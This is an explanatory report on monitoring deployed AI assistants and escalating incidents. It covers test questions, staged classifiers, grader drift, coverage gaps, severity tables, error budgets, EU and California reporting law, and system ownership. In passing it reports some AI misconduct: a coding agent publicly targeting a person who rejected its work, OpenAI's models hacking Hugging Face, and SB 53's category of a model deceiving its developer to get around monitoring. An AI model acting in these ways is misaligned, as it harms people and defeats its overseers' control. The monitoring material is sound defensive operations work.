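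There is little evidence from live services about how well monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated the approach or tool in live production.

### Fixed test questions

A team can also send the live system questions with known answers, perhaps every ten minutes, and mark each reply as a pass or a failure against an answer key. A simple program can check for a number or a date, while longer replies may need a grader. The fixed requests in the previous section detect only changes, but this check also detects a wrong answer that stays the same. If the retailer had asked "How long do I have to return a coat?" at 9:00 on Monday, with 30 days in the answer key, it would have found the fault before the first customer did.

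The main weakness of test questions is that nobody can list every question in advance. If 0.1% of answers are bad, scattered at random, 200 test questions have only an 18% chance of catching at least one. Test questions work much better for faults that affect a whole subject. Someone also has to update the answer key whenever the policy changes, or the test will mark correct new answers as wrong and still accept outdated ones.

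Agents need longer tests because many of their faults appear only after several turns. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly holds conversations with an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The program varies the language and draws on 34 scenario families, including cancellations, large groups and complicated dietary needs. Each conversation has five to nine customer turns, and a language model grades the transcript. Varying the conversations covers more situations than a fixed script would, but makes it harder to compare results from one day to the next.

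### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, of which 0.1% are bad, and its monitor flags 95% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones. Because there are 999 good answers for every bad one, the monitor raises 9,990 false flags a day and only 950 true ones. If a second reviewer, such as a larger language model, keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 855 true flags and 200 false ones remain.

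| Stage | Bad answers | Good answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the monitor | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Kept by the second reviewer | 855 | about 200 | 81% |

If people spent two minutes on each of the monitor's flags, they would need 365 hours a day, the work of about 46 full-time staff. Most of that time would go on good answers, and staff who see that many false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously. The second review cuts the time to about 35 hours a day, assuming that the second reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's. If both wrongly flag the same good answers, many more false flags will reach staff.

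Reducing false flags helps more than catching a few more bad answers. If the monitor caught all 1,000 bad answers, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of good answers rather than 1%, the share would rise to 49%. For similar reasons, Kramár and colleagues counted a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. At its error rates, the strict legal grader would perform very poorly here, producing about 150,000 false flags a day and 970 true ones.

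### Reviewing in stages

Staged review also lets some bad answers through. In the example, the second reviewer dismisses 95 of the monitor's correct flags and never sees the 50 bad answers that the monitor missed. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that discusses how AI companies screen traffic, makes the same point about staged classifiers in general.

The usual response is to make the first stage more sensitive and let the second remove the extra false flags. If the monitor caught 99% of bad answers but wrongly flagged 5% of good ones, the second reviewer would have to check about 51,000 answers a day instead of 11,000. It would pass on 891 true flags, 36 more than before, and about 1,000 false ones, 800 more than before. Whether catching 36 more bad answers justifies the extra checks and false flags depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

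Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system at Anthropic to detect misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A weighted average of their scores then determines whether a request is flagged for refusal. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. At a million requests a day, that would mean 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The trial does not show how many of those refusals would be justified.

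The savings are large because the expensive model checks only a small share of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues put the computing cost of the staged system at about a fortieth of running a single classifier on everything. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic's first published version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the company now estimates the overhead at roughly 1%. Kramár and colleagues found a similar advantage when they used Gemini 2.5 Flash only for requests where their probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

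Leading laboratories now review their own agents' work in automated stages that end with human responders, as SecurityWeek reported of OpenAI in August 2026. This can take much more computing than screening chats for one type of misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports 20% extra computing during development.

### Sampling

Sampling also saves money. In Li's system, a cheap grader scores every answer and a strong grader scores only a sample. The measured cost per call is $0.000195 for the cheap grader and $0.00156 for the strong one. At a million answers a day, using the strong grader alone would cost $1,560 a day. Using the cheap grader on every answer and the strong one on a 10% sample would cost $351 a day ($195 plus $156).

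The sample can be even smaller if it grows when something looks wrong. Li raised the sampling rate for a topic as evidence of a problem accumulated, which cut the total cost to between 21% and 28% of the cost of grading everything with the strong model, but detection was slower.

The team also has to monitor each topic separately. Li simulated a mild fault that affected only one topic and that the cheap grader could not recognise. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fault, even with 30% of answers going to the strong grader, because the healthy topics hid the drop. A monitor that tracked each topic detected it at the same sampling rates.

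Sampling works well for measuring how common a fault is, but badly for finding rare faults. If 0.1% of a million answers are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains one bad answer on average. Checking 100 answers an hour was enough for the retailer only because its fault affected every question about returns, a tenth of all conversations. If a single bad answer can cause serious harm, every answer needs at least a simple check.

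### Shared blind spots

Adding monitors helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models graded the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The panel was statistically equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders.

A model used as a grader often passes wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrated less accurate models in this way, especially models from the grader's own provider. A deployer that uses one provider's models for both the assistant and the grader therefore risks having the grader miss the assistant's errors. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives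 a misleading estimate of their combined reliability.

Switching to a different kind of model does not always help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model graders with cheaper models built for such decisions. Both kinds tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so combining them in stages gained little. In Anthropic's system, however, combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with an external classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

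The information a grader checks against matters as much as the model it uses. If the retailer's grader had checked answers against the assistant's own search index instead of the public policy page, it would have found the same outdated policy and passed every wrong answer. For some faults, ordinary code is a better check than a language model. For example, a few lines of code can compare the total that an ordering agent quotes with the total in the customer's basket.

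### Graders that change

When a provider updates a model used as a grader, scores can change even though the product being graded has not. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that grade essays. All five made the grading stricter or more lenient, with no consistent direction.

The average score can also hide the worst effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals an identical score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific, sensible reason for each score, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, the same version could still distinguish good work from bad.

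Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new grader with about 200 calls on examples from the team's own field before relying on it. If nearly all scores are the same, the team should not use the grader. If the ranking has changed, the team should rescore the old items, but if only the general level has moved, it can adjust the scores. The choice of examples matters because one model in their study appeared much stricter on examples selected for the test than on a wider set of proposals.

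Pinning a grader model, which means asking the provider to keep serving one fixed version, prevents surprise updates but doesn't make the grader consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the same grading with two fixed versions of Claude Sonnet, and verdicts flipped on about 5% of items for one version and 15% for the other. A pinned grader can also go out of date, for example if the product adds a language the grader handles badly.

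Answers that people have already scored help distinguish a change in the grader from a decline in the product. Li keeps a fixed set of these answers, and the current grader rescores one of them at regular intervals. A decline in the product cannot affect these old answers, so if their scores change, the grader must have changed. When Li gave the grader a stricter prompt, the system correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

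The grader has to rescore the fixed set often enough for the team to notice a change in the grader before, or soon after, the main monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise the team may roll back a healthy product. The fixed set can't test how well the grader handles new kinds of question, so people also need to label some recent answers.

### Gaps in coverage

Some monitors work as designed but check the wrong things. For example, Zhang, Wang and Lei compared the coffee-ordering agent's automated quality gate with a full human review of the transcripts. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

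The grader had detected many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of these notes concerned the basket or order confirmation. But the grader could score only three things: whether the agent understood the request, used the brand's tone of voice, and personalised the reply. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. When one test customer mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through a conversation and then asked to confirm the order anyway, the grader filed the safety problem under tone of voice too.

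Nobody had connected the grader's scores to the gate, so even a perfect rubric would not have fixed the problem. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. Zhang, Wang and Lei studied a single product, so their catch rates may not apply elsewhere. But any team can check for the same fault by tracing one bad score through its system to see whether anyone receives it.

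Graders also miss faults when they don't have the instructions the assistant was supposed to follow. A grader that doesn't know about the retailer's 30-day limit, for example, has no reason to object to an answer that says 60 days. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested graders that could see the user's request but not the constraints on the answer, as happens when the constraints are in a hidden system prompt. These graders did nearly as much damage as graders that had not seen the task at all.

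Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring focuses on the step from a model's input to its output, and that none of their 94 sources covered an entire production system. A team can look for gaps by listing the parts of its system, from incoming data to the final action, and noting which monitor would detect a fault in each.

### When silence looks like health

A broken monitor raises no alerts, so from the outside it looks the same as a working monitor on a healthy product. Missing data can also prevent alerts. In LinkedIn's evaluation of AlerTiger, Xu and colleagues skipped the check whenever any value was missing from the recent history. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a live monitor with this rule could stop raising alerts just when a data pipeline fails.

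A team also cannot correct a count of zero for missed faults. If a monitor is known to catch 22% of faults and has no false alarms, a team can estimate the true number by dividing the count by 0.22, so ten flags suggest about 45 faults. Zero flags give an estimate of zero however many faults there are. The ordering agent's gate reported no failures in 100 conversations, and only the human review showed that this was weak evidence that the agent was working properly.

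The basic remedy is a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to confirm that it has run. A separate program raises an alert if the message doesn't arrive. The message should include the number of answers checked, because a monitor can run on time but receive no data.

The team can plant a bad answer to test whether the monitor still detects one, which a heartbeat does not show. The retailer could add a false "60 days" answer to each hourly sample, label it so that it never reaches a customer or the statistics, and raise an alert if the grader passes it. The team would also have reason to check the grader if it flagged no contradictions for a full day, since it usually flags one or two an hour.

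## From alert to incident: thresholds, severity and escalation rules

After an alert, someone has to work out whether the problem is real, how many people it affects and how much harm it could do before anyone declares an incident. They usually have to do this within minutes and without knowing the cause. The retailer's engineer managed it in a quarter of an hour because a single alert pointed to one obvious mistake, but busier services need rules for making this assessment.

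### Grouping and checking alerts

One fault often sets off several monitors. If the retailer had already been checking the age of its search index and asking the assistant a fixed question about returns, both monitors would have raised alerts around 9:00 on Monday, and the grader would have added a third at 10:00. Alerting software can merge alerts that concern the same subject or component and arrive within, say, an hour or two of each other. The engineer would then get a single message containing all three alerts.

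Merging alerts too freely can hide a fault. If the assistant had also started quoting wrong prices that morning, a rule that merged every alert from the grader would have hidden the price fault behind the returns fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends merging and prioritising alerts, but only under rules that others can audit. The rules should never suppress high-severity alerts or new types of anomaly.

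The engineer then reads some of the flagged answers and looks for ordinary explanations, such as an updated grader or a missing batch of data. On Monday, ten of the eleven flagged conversations contained the same wrong figure, which confirmed that the alert was real. Other alerts stay ambiguous, so a time limit helps. If the engineer can't explain the alert within 15 minutes, the team treats it as real.

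The engineer then estimates how many people are affected. Ten wrong answers in a sample of 100, taken from 300 conversations, suggest about 30 affected customers, although the true number could plausibly be 20 or 45. Searching the logs for every returns question would give the exact number, but the engineer doesn't need it yet. A rough estimate is enough to choose a severity level, provided the engineer also knows whether the number is still growing.

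### Severity levels and timers

A severity level turns these estimates into a speed of response. The retailer's table might look like this:

| Level | Test | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible danger to anyone's health or safety | The assistant tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe | Page the engineer and the owner immediately |
| 2 | Wrong answers that could cost 25 or more customers money | The outdated returns period | Page the engineer on duty |
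| 3 | The same, for fewer than 25 customers, or a minor nuisance for many | Wrong opening hours for one shop | Fix during the working day |
| 4 | No effect on customers | A misspelt label in an internal report | Review weekly |

Paging someone means sending a message that interrupts them, at night if necessary. The response depends on the highest severity level that applies, so one customer with a dangerous heater takes priority over a hundred who were given the wrong opening hours.

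The team should rate a fault by how serious it is likely to become. At 9:20 on Monday, about ten customers had the wrong returns period, which is level 3 by a simple count. If nobody had fixed the fault by evening, it would have affected 300. When the team is unsure of the level, it should usually start with the higher one, because lowering it later does little harm.

If the engineer doesn't acknowledge the page within ten minutes, the software pages a backup, and after another ten minutes it pages the owner. With 30 customers an hour getting wrong answers, each ten-minute delay affects about five more. Someone can also acknowledge a page at 3:00 and fall asleep again, so the software should repeat the page if no update follows within half an hour.

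### Alerting on an error budget

The severity table sets out how to respond to a fault, but the team still has to choose the rate of bad answers that triggers a page. With a low fixed limit, a two-minute blip wakes the engineer, but with a high one, a small fault can continue for weeks without triggering a page. An error budget accounts for both the rate of bad answers and how long they last.

The budget is the share of bad answers that the team's target permits. A target of 99% good answers over 30 days permits 1% bad answers. If traffic is steady, then:

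budget used = (share of bad answers ÷ permitted share) × (hours elapsed ÷ hours in the period)

Thirty days contain 720 hours. One hour at 14.4% bad therefore uses 14.4 × 1/720, or 2% of the month's allowance. At that rate the budget would run out in 50 hours. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) suggests three rules as a starting point, which for a 99% target work out as follows:

| Bad answers | Sustained for | Budget used | Response |
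|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 1 hour | 2% | Page someone |
| 6% | 6 hours | 5% | Page someone |
| 1% | 3 days | 10% | Add a task to the work queue |

A 14.4% error rate lasting five minutes uses less than 0.2% of the error budget and does not trigger an alert. The workbook also recommends checking a shorter window, such as the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does.

The percentages need adjusting if traffic isn't steady. The retailer's assistant handles 300 conversations an hour for ten hours a day, or 90,000 in 30 days, so its budget is 900 bad answers. If only 6% of answers are bad for an hour, those 18 answers use 2% of the budget. Monday's fault produced 30 wrong answers in its first hour, 3.3% of the budget, which is enough to page the engineer.

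A single error budget for the whole service can still hide a fault in a small subject. If gift cards come up in 1% of conversations and the assistant gets them all wrong, it can still meet its 99% target. Important subjects need their own budgets, although the error rate for gift cards will be noisy with only three questions an hour. The budget also counts dangerous and clumsy answers equally, so a single level 1 case should trigger a page regardless of how much budget is left.

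### What counts as a good answer

Error budgets were designed for servers, which either return a page or don't. A good answer is much harder to define.

Customer ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, because customers like being told wrongly that they have 60 days to return a coat and dislike being told correctly that they have missed the deadline. Questions the assistant hands to staff are also difficult to classify. Counting every handover as good gives a score of 100% to a broken assistant that hands over everything, while counting every handover as bad gives the team a reason to make the assistant guess.

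The unit used to measure errors also matters. If one of eight replies in a conversation is wrong, the error rate is 12.5%, but the customer may have acted on the wrong reply. For some systems, errors are also discovered too late, as with loans that take a year to go bad.

Most teams use a grader to judge answers, and the grader's mistakes count against the error budget. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would use up the whole budget for a 99% target even if the assistant were perfect. The retailer's grader normally flags one or two answers in every hundred, so the team would have to find out how many of those flags are correct before setting a target. The student policy assistant's grader agreed so little with people about correctness that it could not support an error budget of any size.

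A workable definition therefore lists the faults that count, with examples of each, and is backed by regular human checks on a sample of the grader's decisions. It will leave some things out, but two people applying it should usually reach the same verdict.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many useless alerts start to respond slowly or not at all. The best data on useless alerts come from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 89% of them false.

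Those figures show the burden but don't measure its effect on staff. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. Workload could explain part of this, since a nurse with a very sick patient has more alarms and less time.

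There is less evidence from machine learning. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, several of whom described alert fatigue. One said that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. That is close to the hospital figures, but it is one person's estimate.

Some alerts are accurate but not useful. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi and colleagues, 2022), a study of staff who watch for cyberattacks, found that many of the alarms they dismissed had correctly detected something unusual but legitimate. A drift alert on the first day of a sale is the AI equivalent. Giving the detector the sales calendar might prevent that alert, but a more accurate detector would still raise it because the data has changed.

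The GPU-failure system described earlier had a low rate of useless alerts, but a threshold set to achieve such a rate may miss more real failures.

Describing Google's practice, Sloss sets a limit of two events on average per on-call shift of eight to twelve hours, so that the engineer has time to fix each one properly and write it up. A team that regularly exceeds such a limit can identify the alerts nobody acted on last month and demote or delete them. Sidhu and colleagues advise setting tolerances for false alarms and misses, recording both, and revisiting thresholds monthly or quarterly and after every model update. Their advice is sensible, but Sidhu and colleagues have not tested whether it reduces fatigue.

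### Complaints and staff reports

Monitors miss many incidents, so the process that handles their alerts also needs to accept reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one internal plan for handling possible incidents, whether the company learns of them from automated monitors, employees, support tickets, public reporting forms, regulators or the press. The plan covers how to decide whether something qualifies as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The document doesn't give the severity levels or response times, so outsiders can't judge how well the process works.

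Other companies disclose less. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety policies of eleven AI developers and found clearly described reporting channels in six, and a dedicated framework for investigating and responding to incidents in about half. The companies may have practices they don't publish.

For a deployer like the retailer, the simplest approach is to let support staff raise an alert themselves. A button in the support software could attach the conversation and prompt staff to record what the assistant did, when, and whether the customer has already acted on it. Three reports on one subject in a day might trigger a page, while a single report of an injury would trigger one immediately. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template with two useful instructions, to describe what was observed without guessing at the cause and to mark each date or number as known, estimated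 or unknown.

Complaints are a biased sample. People who trust a wrong medical answer, for example, may never learn that it was wrong. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a service is working.

### Eight criteria tried on ten incidents

Escalation rules can also fail by design, sending serious cases to the bottom of the queue. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such failures by writing a set of criteria and applying it to ten documented cases. Their criteria are for deciding when an incident needs an international response, a much higher bar than waking an engineer, but many of the problems are the same. An assessor works through eight questions:

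1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard the case.
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, discard it.
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate without waiting for harm.
4. Does the case share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
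5. Has a recognised type of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A case escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it reaches level 4 and requires international coordination. Near misses and less severe cross-border cases produce an "alert", which here means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest.

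| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok create sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a person who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
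| Military use of AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian-funded influence campaigns use AI-written news | Escalate |
| Websites plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage case. Gomez and colleagues use the harder cases and their reading of current laws to identify four patterns that cause serious problems to go undetected.

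An escalation rule that waits for confirmed harm can miss serious incidents. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a weapon, but will probably never learn what that person does next. Public-health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report a single case of smallpox immediately.

Judging each event separately can understate severity. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but together they reach 4 or 5.

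Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether it has infringed an obligation "intended to protect fundamental rights", one of the tests in the EU AI Act. California's tests of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are clear but would not cover a breach that causes moderate harm to 10,000 people.

Finally, rules written for discrete events miss harms that have no clear start or end. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single moment in that pattern would prompt a report.

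Gomez and colleagues report that the image and psychological-harm cases escalated because grouping brought them to level 4, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the criteria contain no rule for combining categories. Neither case would have escalated under a literal reading of the criteria, so the assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement.

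The school-shooting case shows a different gap in the criteria, which exclude it because AI did not cause the violence. Yet it is the clearest example in the set of an organisation allegedly failing to escalate an alert. A company that copied the first criterion into its internal rules could dismiss a similar warning.

Gomez and colleagues also wrote the criteria themselves and judged the outcomes, using ten cases chosen to cover known risks. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They applied only their own criteria to the cases, so their conclusions about the laws rest on the legal texts.

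### Adding up small harms

The case for grouping related failures is strong. If each wrong answer about returns costs the retailer's customers £20, no single complaint will look urgent, but 4,200 wrong answers will cost them £84,000. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires European financial firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause.

Grouping by root cause is difficult during a live incident, however, because the team doesn't know the cause yet. It can first group by what it can see, such as the subject of the question and the model and prompt versions, and regroup later.

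Volume is the larger problem. If a service gives a million answers a day and 0.1% of them contain a trivial fault, it accumulates 30,000 faults a month. If the severity rule adds them up, the service is permanently in a severe incident. An organisation has to decide how many small harms equal a large one, and Gomez and colleagues accept that such comparisons are value judgements.

### Escalating when the rate changes

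One proposal for handling continuous harm is to escalate when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks, for example, expect some fraud losses every month and investigate when they exceed a set tolerance. For ChatGPT, a rule that triggers whenever any user shows signs of distress would trigger every week, but a rise in the share of such users from 0.07% to 0.10% would be worth investigating.

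An escalation rule that compares the failure rate with its recent average can miss a slow rise. Suppose a company escalates when the rate is 10% above the average of the previous four weeks, and the rate grows by 2% a week. Each week is only about 5% above that average, so the rule never triggers, even though the rate almost triples in a year. Comparing the rate with a fixed baseline from the start of the year would trigger the rule by the fifth week.

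A rule based only on change also treats the level of harm when measurement began as acceptable. If 500,000 people a week are at risk and the number stays flat, the rule never triggers, so an absolute ceiling is necessary too. Gomez and colleagues include both threshold crossings and sustained increases in their proposal, and warn that without shared definitions each developer will effectively choose its own baseline.

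Small deployers have the opposite problem. A shop that averages four complaints a week about its AI assistant will receive eight or more in about one week in twenty by chance. It would do better to read all eight than to calculate a trend. For deployers of any size, a new classifier or a more visible complaints button can change the measured rate even when the harm has not changed, so the team has to check the measurement before it escalates.

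### When to report outside the organisation

An organisation may also have to report an incident to a public authority, and it decides this separately from severity. OpenAI, for example, uses a broad internal definition of a safety incident and then checks each incident against the laws that apply.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

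California's California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers only developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
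- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

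Only the last can apply before anyone suffers harm. Gomez and colleagues add property damage to the test for stolen weights, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections, and the reporting duty is narrower. The threshold of 50 people applies only to catastrophic risk, so a loss of control that injures one person is reportable.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
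| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so the team should write down when it first knew. The team doesn't need to have found the cause by the deadline. California lets developers amend a report, and the European Commission's draft template leaves the definitive root cause to a final report.

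California's SB 53 is in force. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services or, when they are due within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

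The European duty under Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to changes in the AI rules. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

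Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate EU reporting commitments under a code of practice. In 2026, OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

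Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would require the retailer to report its outdated returns answers. Ordinary deployers are more likely to have to report incidents under contracts, data-protection law or the rules of their industry. DORA's criteria for financial firms, for instance, include whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, and whether disruption lasts more than 24 hours.

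In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The hack illustrates the gap that Gomez and colleagues describe, because an intrusion can be serious without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

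In November, California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the narrower reporting duty in SB 53 still applies.

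## Named owners and the authority to stop a system

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The retailer's response worked on Monday because the engineer knew whom to phone, the head of support could declare an incident, and the engineer had the login for the setting that sent returns questions to staff.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 is a well-documented example of warnings that nobody was required to act on, although it involved ordinary trading software rather than AI. Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million that day. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

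Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on switch. A technician missed one of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

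Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders that it should have treated as complete. The program turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

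Knight had no procedure to guide staff through an incident. Its technology team searched for the cause while the program went on trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have caught the mistake, and that Knight could also have prevented the losses if it had monitored the emails. It also said technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's press release.

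Sending the emails to a named person might not have been enough. The error message referred to a function that had been out of use for nine years, and the recipient would have had about 89 minutes to work out what it meant. The recipient would also have needed a rule for what to do if they still didn't understand the message at 9:30, such as keeping the program off the market.

### What an owner needs

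Ownership starts with an inventory, a list of every deployed system and the person accountable for it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group, recommends a complete inventory of production models with their owners, data, risks and importance to the business. It also recommends listing the prompts, datasets and other components that they depend on. The retailer's entry for its assistant might look like this, with people's names and phone numbers added:

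| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-service assistant on the website |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Deputy | Support operations manager |
| On call | Six engineers, one week each |
| Depends on | Provider's model, prompt, search index, nightly refresh program |
| Controls | One setting for each subject, and one for the whole assistant |
| Who may stop it | Owner, deputy, engineer on call, incident commander |
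| Provider's contact | Emergency support line and account number |

An inventory goes out of date when people change jobs or a department buys an AI service without telling anyone. Checking it against the staff directory and the company's bills for AI services would catch many of these gaps. The inventory should also include old components that can still run. Knight's program could still call Power Peg, even though nobody there had reason to think about it.

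The deputy matters because even a diligent owner is often away. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks works 1,840 hours a year. The retailer's assistant serves customers for ten hours a day, or 3,650 hours a year, so its owner is absent for about half of that time even if she works only during those hours. A deputy who is on holiday at the same time as the owner doesn't help much, and the on-call rota also has to cover evenings and weekends.

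The authority to stop a system is separate from the access needed to do it. The head of support may have the authority to stop the assistant but no login for the settings page, while a junior engineer may have the login but believe that only a director can approve its use. At least one person on duty needs both. The retailer can check this by asking each engineer to change a harmless setting at the start of their week on call.

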